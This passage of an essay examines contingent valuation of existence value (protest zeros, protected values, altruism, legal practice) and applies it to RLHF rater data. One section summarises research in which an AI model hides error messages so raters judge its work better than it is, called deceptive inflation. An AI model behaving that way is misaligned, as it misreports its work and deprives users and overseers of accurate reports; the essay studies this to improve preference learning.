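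The people who blamed Exxon also had a point, since Alaska was suing the company, arguing that it owed the public for the damage. Collins and Rosenberger (2007) describe the same objection to paying for the cleanup of polluted rivers and streams, that people should not have to pay for a problem someone else created. A survey could respect people's entitlement by asking what compensation they would accept, but Carson and colleagues explain that respondents do not believe they personally have the right to sell a public good. The survey therefore asked people to pay for something the state said was already theirs, and about one in six objected.

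### How often people protest, and how researchers code it

In *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010) gathered 254 samples from 157 studies. Protesters made up about 18% of respondents on average, and as many as 59%. Surveys that proposed an entrance fee had more protests, but many other features of survey design made no significant difference. Meyerhoff and Liebe also found that most of the studies did not adequately report how they had identified or handled protesters.

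Among people who offer nothing, protesters are often the majority. Rankin and Robinson cite estimates of 50% to 73%. In the European survey on infectious diseases, the share ranged from 53.5% in the United Kingdom to 78.6% in Hungary. Across all countries, 57% of those who offered nothing said the system was the government's task, and only 17% said it was not worth the money.

These percentages depend on how researchers classify each reason. Rankin and Robinson reviewed 38 surveys from environmental, health and other fields, and found that different researchers put the same reason in opposite categories:

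| Reason for offering nothing | Counted as a true zero | Counted as a protest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot afford it | Most studies | One study |
| Distrusts the program or doubts it will work | A study of adding folate to flour | A study in agriculture |
| Finds it hard to put a money value on the good | A study in health | Several other studies |

It is hard to standardize which answers count as protests, partly because some respondents doubt that the program will work. If the woman in Ohio thinks the bait will fail, zero is the right answer for the program, but the birds may be worth more to her. Whether her answer is a protest depends on whether the researchers want to value the program or the birds, and in many studies they do not specify which.

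The follow-up answers may not be candid. Respondents may be embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they don't care whether a species survives, and find it easier to say that the government should pay. Some of the answers behind a high protest rate may therefore be true zeros.

### Protests that look like support

Halstead, Luloff and Stevens note in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation* that people who object to a survey may skip it, give a zero or offer a positive sum that does not represent their value. Most researchers would miss the protesters who offer a positive sum, because they ask only those who offered nothing to explain why.

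*Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019) surveyed 1,335 people in Germany, mostly from a university mailing list, about how much more they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers treated the animals better. Nearly all of them were also asked the reasons for their answers. If everyone who gave a protest reason is counted, 32.3% were protesters, but the figure falls to 8.7% if they must also have given at least one zero. So almost three-quarters of the protesters had offered money every time they answered.

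The most common reason, at 57% of answers, was that animal welfare is really important and the person wanted to express this through their willingness to pay. Frey and Pirscher did not count this reason as a protest. It fits Kahneman and colleagues' view that dollar amounts express attitudes, but the same option on the list also mentioned contributing a fair share, so we can't tell which part people agreed with.

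Twenty people entered absurd amounts such as 9999999 cents, or almost €100,000. If they explained that this expressed how much they cared, Frey and Pirscher replaced the figure with the highest amount anyone else had given. The treatment of high answers made much more difference than the treatment of protests. The mean extra payment for six eggs, if farmers stopped killing male chicks, was as follows:

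| People included | Mean extra payment |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | €0.97 |
| Without protesters who gave a zero | €1.01 |
| Without any protesters | €1.02 |
| Without unusually high answers | €0.58 |

Even moderate sums could be misleading. Many people wrote that they objected to paying for one improvement at a time but would pay around €10 for a guarantee that the animals were treated well in every respect. The study also left out 325 vegetarians and vegans because they do not buy meat, which may have removed some of the people who care most about animals.

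Sending a message is even easier in a yes-or-no survey. Someone can vote for the highest tax on the list to show support for seabirds, or against the lowest to show contempt for the government. *Preserve or retreat?* (2019), a study of beaches in New South Wales, warns that people who reject every levy may still value beaches they never visit, and may think their existing taxes should cover the cost. We should interpret answers from people who accept every levy just as carefully.

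### Preferences that money may not express

Some people object to the trade itself. In 8% of all answers to the German survey, and 21% of those from protesters who gave a zero, respondents said that animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot settle. Rankin and Robinson quote the economist Freeman's advice that researchers must drop anyone who refuses on ethical grounds to state a monetary value. Dropping them makes the average easier to calculate, but it excludes people because of their moral beliefs.

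Economists can describe one form of this belief as a lexicographic preference, which ranks outcomes the way a dictionary ranks words. The first letter decides the order, and the second matters only if the first letters are the same. For someone who would choose the birds at any price, their fate is the first letter and her income is the second. With *q* equal to 1 if the birds survive and 0 if they don't, her well-being could be

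*v* = *q* + *y*/(1 + *y*).

The income term never reaches 1, however rich she is, so the birds always come first.

In 1995, Clive Spash and Nick Hanley reported on surveys of students and the general public about protecting biodiversity. They classified roughly a quarter of respondents as having lexicographic preferences, and concluded that methods that require people to trade nature against money would not measure what these people wanted. But someone with a strictly lexicographic preference for nature should vote yes at $40 and at any other amount she could pay, so a person who refuses to offer anything because species have rights cannot be acting on that preference.

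The woman in Ohio may have what the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, in 1997, called a protected value, one that a person says she will not trade for anything else, especially money. Such values often concern actions. She may believe that it is wrong to accept money to let the birds die, without believing that she must spend everything she has to save them. That would explain why she names no price for selling but offers only a modest sum, or nothing, when asked to pay.

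Philip Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs suggests why she may refuse even to consider the question. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of him if he considered the choice for a long time, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. If respondents feel the same way about species, they may feel that carefully working out a price, as a survey requires, is wrong.

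A demand for infinite compensation is weaker evidence than it looks. Rankin and Robinson note that when researchers ask what payment people would accept, people may protest by demanding outrageously high sums. But Hanemann's work on substitutes implies that even a person who would pay only $50 for a seabird colony may truthfully say that no sum could make up for losing it.

### Do people with protected values make trades?

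Hardly anyone lives by a strict lexicographic ordering. A person who put the birds' survival ahead of any amount of money would have to spend every spare dollar on tiny improvements in their chances. She would also have no way to choose if two species each had absolute priority and she could save only one.

Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how firmly people hold protected values in experiments published in 2000. People who said they would never allow some harm often accepted it when it was small or unlikely compared with the benefit. Many also gave up the absolute claim when asked to think of counterexamples. Many people who say nature is beyond price probably hold a strong opinion but have not yet considered the exceptions, so a survey that records their answers as infinite values would overstate how much they value nature.

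But people who accept some trades may still refuse to trade for money. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported on surveys of Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Among people who regarded the land or other disputed issues as sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced both. The woman in Ohio might refuse $1,000 to let the seabirds die, yet agree to lose them if that were the only way to save ten other species. Her preference can guide a choice between conservation programs even if she never gives a price.

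### What to record besides the number

A researcher can learn more by changing the offer. *Estimating willingness to pay for public health insurance*, a study in Tunisia, counts people as protesters if they would refuse to join an insurance scheme even if it were free or nearly free, and as true zeros if they would join on those terms. This works for people who distrust the scheme, but it would misclassify the woman who thinks the shipping company should pay for the seabirds as a true zero, because she would gladly accept a program that cost her nothing. To identify her as a protester, the interviewer also has to ask who she thinks should pay and whether she would vote for the program if they did.

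Surveys can let people contribute something other than money. *Exploring the motivations of protesters in contingent valuation*, a study of two areas around national parks in Spain, let people choose between giving a donation, 0.7% of their income or some of their time. Someone who has little money or distrusts the tax office may still offer a weekend's work. The interviewer can ask people who reject any payment to rank the birds against other public goods. If they say that nothing could justify losing the birds, the interviewer can test whether they mean it by presenting a concrete conflict, such as one between the birds and another species.

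Surveys should ask everyone for their reasons, including those who vote yes, and keep the answers in respondents' own words, because a later analyst may need to reclassify them. Surveys should also let a refusal be recorded as a refusal, since nobody can recover what a protest meant once it has been entered as $0. This option also matters when AI models answer such questions.

For the invented survey of 1,000 people, researchers could then report all three averages, which range from $40 to $60, and how many of the 200 protesters objected to the tax, to who would pay, to the program, or to the idea of setting a price.

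## Should these preferences count in decisions?

Even if a survey proved that the woman in Ohio would give up $40 to save the seabirds, an agency weighing the program's costs and benefits would still have to decide whether to count her $40. Carson would count it whatever her reasons. But depending on those reasons, an analyst who counts it may be including a benefit without its matching cost, or including a preference that may have nothing to do with her own well-being.

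### Altruism and double counting

*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom 2004) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who live together on separate budgets and could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. It has a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and, because they are fond of each other, another $50 for the other to have theirs. The apartment passes a cost-benefit test only if the analyst counts the $50 amounts, which raise the total benefit from $200 to $300.

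If they take the apartment and split the rent, Alice pays $125 for a room worth $100 to her, and so does Bob. Each is $25 worse off before we consider their affection, and affection makes it worse, because Alice is also sorry about Bob's loss. The $300 total included her pleasure in his lounge but left out her regret at his rent. If the extra rent is *c* and each gives the other's well-being half the weight of their own, each gains

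(100 − *c*/2) + ½(100 − *c*/2) = 1.5 × (100 − *c*/2),

which is positive only when *c* is below $200. Their concern for each other magnifies the gain or loss but cannot turn one into the other.

Economists call this pure altruism: Alice cares about Bob's overall well-being as he sees it. A paternalistic altruist cares about one part of another person's life, such as health, whatever that person thinks of the price. Suppose two neighbors can get clean water for $250, split equally, and the other figures stay the same. Each neighbor's gain then depends on the kind of concern:

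| What each cares about | Own water | Other's water | Own payment | Other's payment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The other's overall well-being | $100 | $50 | −$125 | −$62.50 | −$37.50 |
| Only the other's access to clean water | $100 | $50 | −$125 | $0 | $25 |

In the second row, both neighbors want the project, and $300 is the right total.

Milgrom's *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) is a chapter in Hausman's book from the Exxon-funded conference. According to Bergstrom, Milgrom held that analysts should add up private values and leave out sympathy. Hanemann objected that altruism is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other. Hanemann is right, but Alice and Bob's analyst counted only the pleasant half of their sympathy, which is a mistake however legitimate the motive. An analyst who followed Milgrom's rule would avoid that mistake but would also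 reject the clean water that both neighbors want.

Large sums can depend on whether these preferences count. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone.

Private values can also be too strict a test when people would like to make gifts. Suppose each dollar of benefit to Bob matters as much to Alice as two dollars of her own. She would pay $110 for a project worth only $100 to him, even though it fails the test of private values. But they would both be happier still if she gave him the $110. Bergstrom proves, under standard assumptions about preferences and costs, that once no such gifts are left to make, if a little more of a public good costs more than the sum of its private values, no increase can benefit someone without harming someone else.

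The argument has much less force against existence value in the strict sense. If the woman in Ohio wants the seabirds to survive for their own sake, her concern resembles the neighbors' concern for clean water, and the survey has not left out any cost to the birds, because the tax does not fall on them. If part of her $40 is for the pleasure of birdwatchers, Milgrom's objection applies to that part, because the birdwatchers will pay the tax too. Bequest value is a harder case because future people cannot answer a survey, so an analyst who excludes what their grandparents would pay on their behalf may leave them out altogether.

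### How altruism affects a vote

Bergstrom considers a typical survey question about the most a household would pay to increase the whooping crane population by 10%. A respondent might name the sum she would give if the cranes depended on her alone, or the largest tax she would accept for herself and people like her. If she cares about other taxpayers, the first sum would probably be larger. Bergstrom thinks cost-benefit analysis needs the second, and a ballot on a compulsory tax comes close to measuring it.

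A ballot sets the same tax for people who value the program differently. Johansson and Kriström (2021), in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, work through a case in which two people each have an income of 20,000. The program is worth 198 to the first person for her own sake, and she is a pure altruist toward the second. If it is worth 394 to him, she would vote yes at any tax up to about 264, because he would gain more than he paid. If it is worth only 132 to him, she would stop at about 159, because above that he would lose too much. Pure altruism can therefore raise or lower a survey's estimate.

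Researchers could solve this problem by telling her that everyone will pay exactly what the program is worth to them. But she would then have to name her own maximum, and open-ended questions don't ensure that a truthful answer is in her interest. Johansson and Kriström suggest asking one group about private value and another about total value, with follow-up questions to identify pure altruists. That seems optimistic, because how people divide a total among motives depends heavily on the list of motives they see.

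### Where would the list end?

In 1992, Donald Rosenthal and Robert Nelson argued in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* that existence value should stay out of cost-benefit analysis. Crowards (1997), in *Nonuse Values and the Environment*, quotes their worry that "the range of possible existence values may well be limitless". People can care about a historic church they will never visit, or strangers' jobs. If the seabird program closed a shipping route, people's concern for the sailors would belong among the program's costs.

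Kopp (1992), in *Why existence value should be used in cost-benefit analysis*, argued against Rosenthal and Nelson in the same journal. Kopp regarded existence value as a very pure public good. Cost-benefit analysis already includes other public goods, so they need a reason to exclude this one.

The long list of possible existence values is a weak reason to exclude them from decisions. Crowards cites Alan Randall's point that a small loss of something abundant should matter very little to people, which removes most candidates. Rosenthal and Nelson's worry is more serious if we ask who chooses which values to survey. An agency that surveys the public about birds but never about sailors will produce totals that favor birds. If it runs a separate survey for each concern, the sum of the results may not match the value people place on all the effects together. It would do better to ask people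 to vote on the whole proposal, with the effects on birds and sailors described together.

Accepting every motive also means accepting some that few people would defend. In *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism*, Aldred (1994) notes that the usual model of altruism also fits someone who values a nature reserve because it makes a person he dislikes worse off. An agency that excludes values based on spite has to judge motives, so it can no longer say that motives are irrelevant.

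### Welfare and commitment

In 1977, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished two reasons for helping others, sympathy and commitment. If the thought of the dying birds distresses the woman in Ohio, she acts from sympathy, and saving them makes her better off. If their deaths would not distress her but she thinks it wrong to let them die, she acts from commitment. Sen, as quoted by Aldred, described commitment as choosing an act that a person "believes will yield a lower level of personal welfare to him" than another available act.

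Aldred defines existence value as "utility in the absence of welfare". Economists use "utility" for whatever ranks a person's choices, and she can rank the birds highly even if they don't make her own life better. The *v* in the definition of WTP stands for her well-being, but a vote shows only what she would choose, so treating the two as the same requires a further assumption.

Mitchell and Carson defended that assumption in a 1989 book. They argued that people who choose on ethical grounds get satisfaction from living up to norms they have absorbed, so their choices are self-interested. Aldred agrees that an ethical choice need not involve sacrifice, but this doesn't show that it never does. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann apply Sen's phrase "definitional egoism" to economic theories that classify ethical motives as self-interest. If every choice makes the chooser better off by definition, we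 learn nothing about her welfare from what she chose.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason for a choice, not in the welfare the person expects from it. On this reading, someone can act from commitment and also feel good about it, so a survey could not identify commitment simply by asking people whether they expect to be happier.

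The distinction can reverse the result of a cost-benefit test. Suppose the woman would pay $10 to spare herself sadness and another $30 because she thinks it is right, and the tax is $25. She votes yes because the $40 she would pay in total is $15 more than the tax, but she ends up $15 worse off because only $10 of it reflects her welfare. An agency should count $10 if it wants to know whether a program makes people better off, and $40 if it wants to know what people would support. In a damage claim, the polluter would owe her $10 if the law compensates only for lost welfare.

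Economists have tried to fit commitment into the calculation. In other work from 1992 that Crowards describes, Kopp divided well-being into self-interest and ethical concern, so that what a person gives up to keep a commitment counts as her willingness to pay. This assumes that she would abandon the commitment at some price. Crowards prefers a safe minimum standard, under which society commits to protecting, for example, a viable breeding population, and economists compare the costs and benefits of the options that do so. This avoids putting a price on duty, but somebody must still decide what to protect, an issue Crowards himself raises about ethical approaches. If thousands of species qualify, the government will have to choose among them, and the cost of protecting each will matter again.

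### Losses that nobody notices

Now suppose the seabirds die out and the woman in Ohio never hears about it. Whether she has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well:

| What well-being depends on | Birds die and she finds out | Birds die and she never finds out | Birds survive but she hears that they died |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only her experiences | A loss if it upsets her | No loss | A loss if it upsets her |
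| Whether the world is as she wants it | A loss | A loss | No loss, except that she did not want to be upset |

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is the best-known argument against the first view. The machine would give someone a lifetime of wonderful experiences, none of them real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Derek Parfit's 1984 example counts against the second view. He imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger is cured long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Parfit found it implausible that the cure makes his own life better.

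The case of the remote seabirds is closer to Parfit's stranger than to the experience machine. People who refuse to plug in mostly want their own friendships and achievements to be real, and a bird on a distant island is not part of the woman's life in that way. So one can reject the experience view and still doubt that an unnoticed extinction harms her. But even if it doesn't, she may have wanted the birds to live for their own sake, and it would be odd to call that wish fulfilled just because she never learned of the extinction.

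Economists' formulas fit the second view, because *q* in the definition of WTP changes when the birds die, whether or not she knows. Economists are less consistent. Crowards quotes Randall as saying that people place no value on resources "of whose existence or usefulness they are entirely unaware". Richard Bishop and Michael Welsh replied that someone may never have had a chance to learn about a species that would matter to her. She might also wish, in general, that people not wipe out species through carelessness, which would include birds she has never heard of. If she has no such wish and would start to care only when the interviewer described the birds, it is harder to say what she had lost before the interview.

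On the experience view, a company that hides a spill reduces the damage, and the officials who announce it cause some of the harm. Even someone who accepts this view as an account of well-being therefore has good reason not to base damages on experience alone. Kopp argued that if the public is entitled to compensation, people should learn of the loss. A survey that describes the damage accurately then measures what informed people would want. An agency can use that figure to choose a policy, but it can call the figure a sum of harms people have already suffered only if it accepts the second view.

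### Law and official practice in 2026

US law has recognized non-use losses since the Ohio ruling. *Legal obstacles for contingent valuation methods in environmental litigation* (Israel, Martin and colleagues, 2017) sets out the rules for damage claims. Regulations under the Oil Pollution Act define the value of a natural resource to include what people get from "knowing a natural resource will be available for future generations". That wording fits a loss people know about better than one they never discover. The Superfund regulations allow claims for what the public loses until a resource recovers, and official guidance counts non-use value as part of that loss. Both sets of rules permit surveys, but Israel and colleagues describe surveys as a last resort, after measures based on restoration.

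Israel and colleagues, one of whom was a lawyer at BP, reported that no court had relied on a contingent valuation survey to set natural resource damages. In 2000, a federal judge excluded the survey about DDT off Los Angeles, which had put the loss at $575 million and was one of the two that had clearly passed their scope tests. Respondents had read that peregrine falcons on that coast could not hatch eggs, but the government's own experts admitted that the falcons were increasing. In 1991, an Idaho court rejected a figure for steelhead killed by a pesticide spill in the Little Salmon River, because it came from a survey about doubling the fish runs in the whole Columbia River Basin. Both courts objected that the survey did not match the injury, and neither ruled that existence value cannot count.

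For new regulations, the main guidance is Circular A-4 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Circulars* page lists a major revision dated November 9, 2023. OMB rescinded that revision on February 12, 2025, and reinstated the 2003 version. Its list of memoranda shows no further change to A-4 through June 2026. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought 2025) likewise rescinded the companion guidance on federal programs and reinstated a 1992 version. Agencies still had to weigh costs and benefits in November 2026, when Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant argued that tax rules should be exempt, according to *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026).

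The restored 2003 version still recognizes non-use value, including existence and bequest value, and accepts well-designed surveys as a way to estimate it. Its position on altruism is close to Bergstrom's. Agencies need not measure people's general concern for each other's welfare, because it adds to both benefits and costs, but they should consider selective concern in both.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often borrows values from earlier studies instead of running a new survey for each rule. For its 2015 and 2024 rules on wastewater from power plants, it combined published surveys to estimate what households would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes, including non-use value. Carson describes a database of such studies that Environment Canada maintains with the EPA. Borrowing saves money, but the Idaho case shows the danger of applying a value estimated for one loss to another of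 a different size in a different place.

The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, also allows stated preference surveys for goods without market prices. In 2021, the Treasury added guidance on valuing changes in reported life satisfaction. A survey on the seabirds could include the Ohio woman's full $40, but a life satisfaction measure would reflect her concern only if the birds' fate changed how satisfied she felt.

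## What follows for AI systems that learn human preferences

An agency can run a cost-benefit test without survey answers, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has only people's answers to learn from. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant way of fine-tuning language models toward human aims and describes four steps. Hired raters compare possible outputs. The company combines their judgments when several raters have compared the same outputs. It trains a reward model on the results, which can score any output, and then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher scores.

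### Ratings as stated preferences

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and 95% if it is 3 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so if 73 of 100 raters choose A, its fitted lead is about 1.

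Like the comparisons used to train a reward model, a contingent valuation question is a choice between two outcomes. Survey respondents have to consider a tax when they choose, but raters don't, so the reward model has to infer the strength of a preference from how often raters choose the same outcome.

A comparison can reveal Ben's concern for the seabirds, which his shopping could not. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof that enough comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of events, up to a constant, if raters see everything and choose as the formula says. RLHF can therefore learn preferences that inverse reinforcement learning misses, if someone asks about them and the answers are sound.

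These answers are stated preferences, because the rater doesn't pay for the output she prefers and usually never uses it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, likewise conclude from earlier studies that ratings are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. A 2023 blog post, the University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, linked such ratings to the Exxon Valdez surveys. It warned that stated preferences respond too much to superficial wording and too little to substance. (It also repeated the mistaken story that a court relied on the Alaska survey.)

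Other systems learn from clicks, purchases or demonstrations, in which people make choices that affect themselves. These choices don't reveal existence value, as economists found when they studied shopping. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, proves a similar result about equity. When no one person's choices can affect how others fare, people who care about equality can make the same choices as people who don't, although they would choose differently if they were setting policy.

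Even a preference that affects behavior may show up only in close decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a traveler whose perfectly accurate test shows no dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine him, so the decision reveals nothing about how an official weighs freedom against public health. The decision is more informative if he has symptoms and no test result. People may also still be learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that if we assume only that a person's choices become nearly optimal over time, an observer can learn which option is best for her but not, in general, how much better it is than the others.

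### The value that nobody chose

Economists who assumed weak complementarity set non-use value to zero before they saw any data. A designer can likewise give an outcome zero value by leaving it out of the reward function. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimizing an incomplete objective will deplete the things the objective omits, because they compete for resources with the things it includes.

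Researchers have proved that behavior can leave a preference undetermined and that omissions can do serious harm. The economics also suggests that unvisited places and remote species are especially likely to be omitted. That inference is fairly safe for systems that learn only from behavior, but less clear for a language model. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about wetlands and seabirds, so the default value it gives them is probably not exactly zero, but neither the designer nor the user has chosen that value. Designers could at least write down which outcomes their training data never covered and what value the system assigns to them.

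### Do raters have a reason to tell the truth?

A rater who works by the hour on outputs she will never use lacks the stake in the outcome that Carson and Groves's theory requires. She may be honest anyway, but her incentives come from how the company checks and pays her.

One way to check raters is to reward them for agreeing with each other. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) study a scheme that pays a rater according to how many pairs of items she ranks in the same order as a peer. They prove that truthful ranking is her best strategy when all raters see noisy versions of the same true order and nobody knows in advance which items are likely to rank higher. The scheme might suit a panel judging the quality of research papers.

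Paying raters for agreement doesn't suit people who want different things and know which view is more common. Suppose that 30% of raters would protect a wetland and everyone knows this. A rater in the minority agrees with a random peer 30% of the time if she tells the truth and 70% of the time if she lies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simple agreement payments can lead people to hide minority views. Coyne makes a related point about quality checks. Agreement is a sensible test when raters are trying to find a fact or apply the designers' policy, but not when they are supposed to represent the public's varied preferences.

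Raters who do care about the result may gain by exaggerating their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that they nearly always can in a standard model of RLHF. The reward model infers the strength of a preference from its consistency, so a rater can exaggerate by choosing her side every time, even when she finds the decision close. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with one existing method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, she does this by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

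Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using medians. Suppose three people want an assistant to protect 0, 10 and 80 acres of marsh. If it protects the average of what they say, truthful answers give 30 acres, but the third person can get the 80 she wants by saying 230. If the assistant uses the median, it protects 10 acres and she gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median also ignores how strongly she feels, just as it does in a survey. The researchers prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in general. With *k* raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie can produce a result only 1/*k* as good as the best one.

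These theorems show what raters could gain by lying, but not how often they lie. Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave differently when they think they are training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which a player can accept a proposed split of money or reject it and leave both sides with nothing. Players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where the study took place, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the stakes were $1 to $6.

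People therefore answer differently when they believe their answers have influence, but those answers may not be a better guide to what they want for themselves. In Sagoff's terms, the players may have switched from acting as consumers to acting as citizens. The researchers didn't ask about motives, though, and in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says players may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A company could learn more by telling raters how it will use their answers and asking whether they are judging for themselves or for everyone.

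### Do ratings respond to size?

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which simple comparisons favor the wrong model. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 to the user. The other improves the answers to two other questions, each by 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more useful. The general proof considers two people who agree on which answer is better for every question but disagree about which questions matter most. They make identical comparisons but prefer different models, so no method that uses only the comparisons can choose the right model for both.

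The Bradley-Terry formula scores an improvement by how often people prefer the improved answer, so it doesn't measure how much the improvement matters to them. It gives similar scores to fixing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone prefers the improved answer in both cases.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy comes directly from environmental economics. They asked five people to state the most they would be happy to spend for the better answer in each pair, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. In a small test with 401 cases, training on the amounts picked the model that the person preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. This is good evidence that stated amounts contain information that comparisons lack.

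It doesn't show that the amounts are accurate. Nobody had to pay, and Whitfill and Slocum rely on the finding that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly. That finding comes from the experiments that Carson and Groves dismiss. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each person's amounts by how much that person's amounts vary. This deals with Kahneman's problem of people who just use bigger numbers, but it removes any real difference between someone who cares a lot about everything and someone who cares little. Their checks did not include a scope test.

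Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. They found four pairs of similar requests in which one was clearly worse. In 7.9% of cases, the rater scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. Three other pairs meant the same thing in different words, yet the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request reworded.

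Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some ratings reflect no preference at all. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But how researchers treat inconsistent raters matters as much as how they treat protesters in a survey. More consistent raters scored requests as about 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything 100 can hardly be inconsistent. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is still an open question whether leaving people out produces a better AI model.

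Judging from the survey record, a proper scope test for RLHF would give separate groups of raters the same pair of plans and change only the size of the damage. One group might choose between draining and sparing 5 acres of wetland, and another group between draining and sparing 500. The plan that drains the wetland needs an advantage, such as a saving, large enough to divide the raters. If 99% of them would spare the wetland in both versions, the reward model will show the same gap for 5 acres as for 500.

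### What raters cannot see

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the installation succeeded or the assistant hid a failure. If she tends to assume it succeeded, she rates the assistant highly when no error appears, and it learns to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that when raters see only part of what happens, standard RLHF rewards outcomes for how good they look. An assistant trained this way may make its work appear better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation. It may also put effort into making a good impression even when that harms the task, which they call overjustification. At least one of these occurs whenever the best-looking behavior isn't the best. The proof assumes a simplified rater, but the paper cites two 2024 studies that found deceptive behavior in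 practice when raters had limited information or time.

Designers can sometimes infer what a rater wants if they know what she saw and what she believed about what she didn't see. In other cases, no number of ratings is enough to determine what she wants. Existence value is an extreme case because it concerns outcomes that people may never see. Contingent valuation interviewers describe an outcome before asking about it. By analogy, raters could get an independent account of the consequences as well as the assistant's own report, but this works only if someone knows the consequences.

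### What a forced choice leaves out

Some RLHF datasets let raters answer "no preference". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the usual method records this answer as half a vote for each option, which pulls the two scores together. Three raters might give this answer for different reasons when asked to choose between draining half a wetland and draining all of it. One doesn't care, another finds both plans unacceptable, and a third thinks the owner should decide. The reward model learns the same thing from all three, and it would learn even less about why they hesitated if they had to choose.

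*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) argues more broadly that a comparison doesn't show why someone chose an answer or how much she cared, and doesn't let her separate her own taste from her view of a public good. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends ratings on an absolute scale, which preserve more of the differences between people. A low score for both plans would at least identify the second rater.

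Existence value surveys suggest that researchers should record when raters refuse to choose, and why. Raters could have separate options for "I don't know", "both are unacceptable" and "this is not mine to decide". None of these sources tests whether this improves a trained model. The options would also attract raters who want to finish quickly, so researchers would need to check the reasons.

### A wetland its owner never visits

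Suppose an AI assistant manages Ruth's farm, which includes a 20-acre wetland she has never visited. A neighbor offers $8,000 for permission to drain the wetland and plant it. Ruth would want at least $20,000 to make up for losing it, but the assistant doesn't know this.

The assistant can learn almost nothing from her behavior about how much she values the wetland. She would rent out fields, buy seed and read the accounts in the same way whether it was worth $20,000 to her or nothing. She has never drained it, but if draining had always cost more than the land would earn, an owner who cared nothing about the wetland would have left it alone too. Turning down a clear profit of $3,000 from draining it would be stronger evidence that she values it, although she might have done that to avoid the noise and trouble.

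Now suppose the assistant learns from her ratings of its plans. Plan A leaves the wetland alone. Plan B earns $8,000 more, and the summary she reads does not mention the wetland. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the extra money comes from draining it, an expected loss of $2,000, so plan B looks $6,000 better. If $4,000 is worth one point in the Bradley-Terry formula, her ratings would come out as follows:

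| What Ruth reads about plan B | Value of B to her, compared with A | Chance that she prefers B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8,000 more income | +$6,000 | 82% |
| $8,000 more income, and the wetland is gone | −$12,000 | 5% |

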